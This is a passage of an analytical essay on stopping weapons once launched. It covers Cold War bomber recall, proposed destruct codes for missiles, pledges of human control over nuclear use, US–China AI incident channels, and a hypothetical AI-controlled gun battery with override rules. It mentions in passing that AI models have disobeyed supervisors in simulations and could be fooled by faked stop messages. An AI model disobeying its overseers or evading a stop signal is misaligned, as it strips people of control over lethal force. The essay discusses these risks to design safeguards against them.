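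The agreement didn't end deliberate collisions. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* in the Black Sea, though nobody fired. The Soviet Union said the American ships had entered its territorial waters, whereas the agreement had been written for the high seas.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement, in which governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning. Some of the naval rules would carry over easily, since a programmer can forbid an uncrewed boat to aim at a passing ship. The annual meeting may be harder to copy, because the owner of a trained model may not be able to explain why it turned to port, as a captain could.

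### Stopping: bombers that turned back and missiles that can't

In early 1958 the US Air Force ordered its alert bombers to take off automatically in a defence emergency. To prevent an accidental war, crews would fly to a set point on their route and turn for home unless they received a "go" word, according to the Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. In tests, 95% of the aircraft received the word. The other 5% would have turned back from a real attack, a small loss for a force that size.

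The memorandum presents this as a gain for deterrence. The bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and so escape destruction on the ground, because taking off didn't commit them to an attack. It adds that the Air Force would certainly not want to launch missiles on such a warning, since it couldn't recall them.

The United States still can't destroy its own nuclear missiles after launch. Engineers put explosives on missiles for test flights so that a safety officer can destroy any that go off course, but the Strategic Air Command refused to have them on operational missiles. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) traces the refusal to a fear that the Soviet Union would discover the destruct signal and use it to blow up the whole force in the air. Yet in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised that if either launched a nuclear weapon by accident,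 it would make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposes that satellites relay a destruct code to a receiver on the warhead. The code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If the receiver accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has about one chance in 43 million of finding it.

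Theft of the destruct codes by a spy was a bigger worry than guessing. An enemy that stole the codes would know it had them and would face no threat from those missiles, so a one-in-ten chance of theft can't be treated as a one-tenth reduction in the threat. Frankel proposes storing the codes in separate places, so that one theft affects only some of the missiles, or splitting each code between several centres. He also proposes a second code that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. Leaders who were certain that they meant to attack could send it, which would make the missile as irrevocable as it is today.

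When a missile is destroyed after launch, the target needs to know it. Disarming the warhead quietly would be the cheapest method, but the target would still see the missile coming and might retaliate. The target might also suspect that an ordinary explosion was a trick. Frankel therefore considers setting off the warhead in space at very low power, since the target could detect the X-rays. He also wants the control centre to send the target the missile's position and path automatically.

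### Does a destruct button weaken the threat?

Frankel argues that a destruct button could make the threat to launch on warning more credible. A president warned of an attack has only a few minutes to decide whether to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive, and the enemy may well doubt that anyone would launch on such short notice. With a destruct button, the president could launch and then use the flight time, about 20 minutes, to find out whether the warning was real.

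Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, objects that crews may become complacent if they think a button can undo a launch. Frankel himself mentions that a president might use the button to "play chicken", although he finds this unrealistic. Suppose a president would launch on one false alarm in 100 without the button, and on half of them with it. There would be 50 times as many mistaken launches, so the button would have to work at least 98% of the time to keep the number of mistaken explosions from rising.

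Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were extremely uncomfortable with adding a recall device to their missiles because any extra part could fail, though they preferred such a device to a lock that could prevent firing at all.

Allen and Levin think that modern encryption and chip security have resolved the old fear of sabotage, and they want a recall device on the missiles that will replace America's current land-based force. They may be right about the radio link, but better encryption doesn't protect against complacency or a stolen code.

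### Promises of human control, and a line for AI incidents

Officials have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the decision to fire. The 2022 American nuclear policy review says the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year, and Biden and Xi agreed on the general principle of human control in 2024.

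These statements may still allow a president to choose a response in peacetime and a machine to carry it out years later, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, because a human has in some sense made the decision. They also don't require that anyone be able to stop a launch once it has begun.

Meanwhile, AI is moving into the work that precedes nuclear decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast streams of data. Kimball warns that the speed AI allows may leave people too little time to oversee the decisions or the plans behind them.

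The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is unclear how much control leaders have if they rely on an AI system's assessment of a warning. It calls on every nuclear-armed country to hold regular, independent reviews of how its weapons might be used by accident or without authority, and to cover AI in these fail-safe reviews. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states need to turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

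The United States and China have gone a little further on communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026 they announced a channel for AI incidents and, separately, a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the first channel is for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government says "AI incidents". They probably mean the same thing, but it would be worth settling this before the two governments have to decide whether a drone malfunction counts as an incident.

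On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a planned U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings of serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they need a hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology, for which they write, also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or containing conflict. Such a system could help where a line breaks under stress, as critics have long feared the Washington–Moscow link would, but it would not have helped when China's defence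 minister did not take the call.

### Who may stop a committed AI agent, and how it knows

Suppose an AI agent runs the coastal battery, and the state wants somebody to be able to stop it. Frankel's rule for missiles was that whoever has authority to launch a missile should also have authority to destroy it, but that different people lower down the chain should handle the two jobs. For the battery, this means the technicians who maintain the agent shouldn't also hold the code that stops it.

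The officer in the earlier example recognized nine in ten false alarms and spared half of the real intruders. With three such officers, the result also depends on how many of them have to agree.

| Who can stop the battery | False alarms stopped | Real intruders spared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One officer | 90% | 50% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| All three together | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 50% |

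If any one of the three officers can stop the guns, the state comes close to the point, about 89%, at which the neighbour starts crossing. A majority rule spares no more intruders than a single officer would, but it cuts mistaken executions from one in 1,000 years to one in about 3,600. This assumes that the officers judge independently. If all three look at the same misleading screen or defer to the same machine, the second and third officers add very little protection.

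Since models have disobeyed supervisors in simulations, the stop signal should work without the agent's cooperation. A test missile's destruct charge works regardless of what the guidance computer does. The equivalent for the battery is a switch in the firing circuit that the agent can't reach.

A stop message is easier to authenticate if it is a random code agreed in advance, with no meaning of its own, because an ordinary program can check it. Anyone can write "stop, this is a false alarm", and a language model might believe it. However, the code proves only who sent the message. If a faked voice from headquarters has convinced an officer that the fleet on her screen is a drill, she will send the correct code even though the fleet is real.

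### How long the guns should wait

A ten-minute wait would have given NORAD officers enough time to dismiss the November 1979 alarm. In June 1980, it would have been enough only if someone had been willing to act before NORAD's formal report, which came after 29 minutes.

An agent loses little by waiting if it can still carry out the punishment afterwards. It can wait a week to seize a deposit that the neighbour has already locked into a contract, but it can't wait twenty minutes to act against boats that can leave with their catch in fifteen. The Air Force's bombers had hours to turn back, whereas Allen and Levin put a land-based missile's whole flight from the United States to Russia at about half an hour. So an owner who wants time for an override should choose a punishment that doesn't have to be quick, and a weapon that the other side can't destroy in the meantime.

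### One false alarm, two designs

At 3:10 a.m., a thunderstorm produces a radar track beyond the line. The battery alerts the officer and waits ten minutes. She looks at the raw radar picture, sees rain, and doesn't want the guns to fire, but lightning has knocked out her radio link.

A broken mast keeps an officer's codes from reaching a gun battery. If the battery is designed to fire unless it receives a stop code, it sinks a fishing boat that was on the right side of the line, even though she sends the code repeatedly. If the battery needs a fire code before it can fire, the boat is unharmed because she doesn't send one.

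On another night, the sky is clear and the neighbour's fleet really does cross, with a jammer running on the lead boat. The first battery fires. The second waits for an order that the jammer blocks, so the fleet goes home with a full catch and will presumably return.

A battery that fires when its communication link goes silent is therefore prone to firing by mistake. It also gives anyone who wants a war an opportunity to start one by faking a radar track and cutting the link. A battery that holds fire when the link goes silent gives its target a reason to cut it. Missiles with a destruct button would belong to the first kind, because they continue unless somebody stops them. The bombers of 1958 belonged to the second.

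The size of each risk depends on why the link fails. The table uses the single officer again, with one false alarm a century. In the second column, the link is down 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. In the third, the storms and faults that cause false alarms also knock out the link half the time. The last column gives the neighbour's extra expected loss from crossing if its jammer always works. That loss has to be at least 10 to deter the neighbour.

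| If the link is silent, the battery | Mistaken executions, unrelated failures | Mistaken executions, shared failures | Extra loss from crossing with a jammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires | One in 690 years | One in 180 years | About 95 |
| Holds | One in 1,050 years | One in 2,000 years | None |
| Fires one time in six | One in 970 years | One in 750 years | About 16 |

In the last row, which uses Schelling's lottery, the battery rolls a die when it receives no signal and fires on a six. Jamming is no longer worthwhile, because a one-in-six chance of losing the fleet outweighs the catch. In a storm, the battery also makes far fewer mistakes than one that always fires when it receives no signal.

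A jammer that always works is also a severe test. If the neighbour can block the link only some of the time, a battery that holds fire when the link is silent still deters it until the jammer succeeds in about 79% of crossings. With the 10,000-point weapon, that figure rises to more than 99%. An owner whose threat is much larger than it needs to be can usually let the weapon hold fire and still deter an attack.

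### What to tell the other side

The state could keep the override secret and let the neighbour believe that nobody can stop the guns. Secrecy would gain the state little, since the threat already deters with the officer in place, and it would create risks. A skipper whose engine has failed wouldn't know there was anyone to call. A government that believed a war was about to start automatically might decide to bomb the battery first.

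If the state tells its neighbour that an override exists and how to send evidence to the people who hold it, the neighbour can use the ten minutes to send that evidence. The state should be more careful about sharing details. If the neighbour knows exactly what convinces the officer that an alarm is false, it can fake that evidence, and if it knows her name, it can try to bribe her.

The rule for silence is harder to keep secret, because the neighbour can discover it by jamming the link. This favours a rule that still works when everyone knows it. If a battery secretly holds fire when the link goes silent, it deters jamming only until somebody tries it. The state can announce the die-rolling battery's rule, and could prove it by inviting the neighbour to watch drills with the guns loaded with blanks. It would take 17 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing the guns fire at least once.
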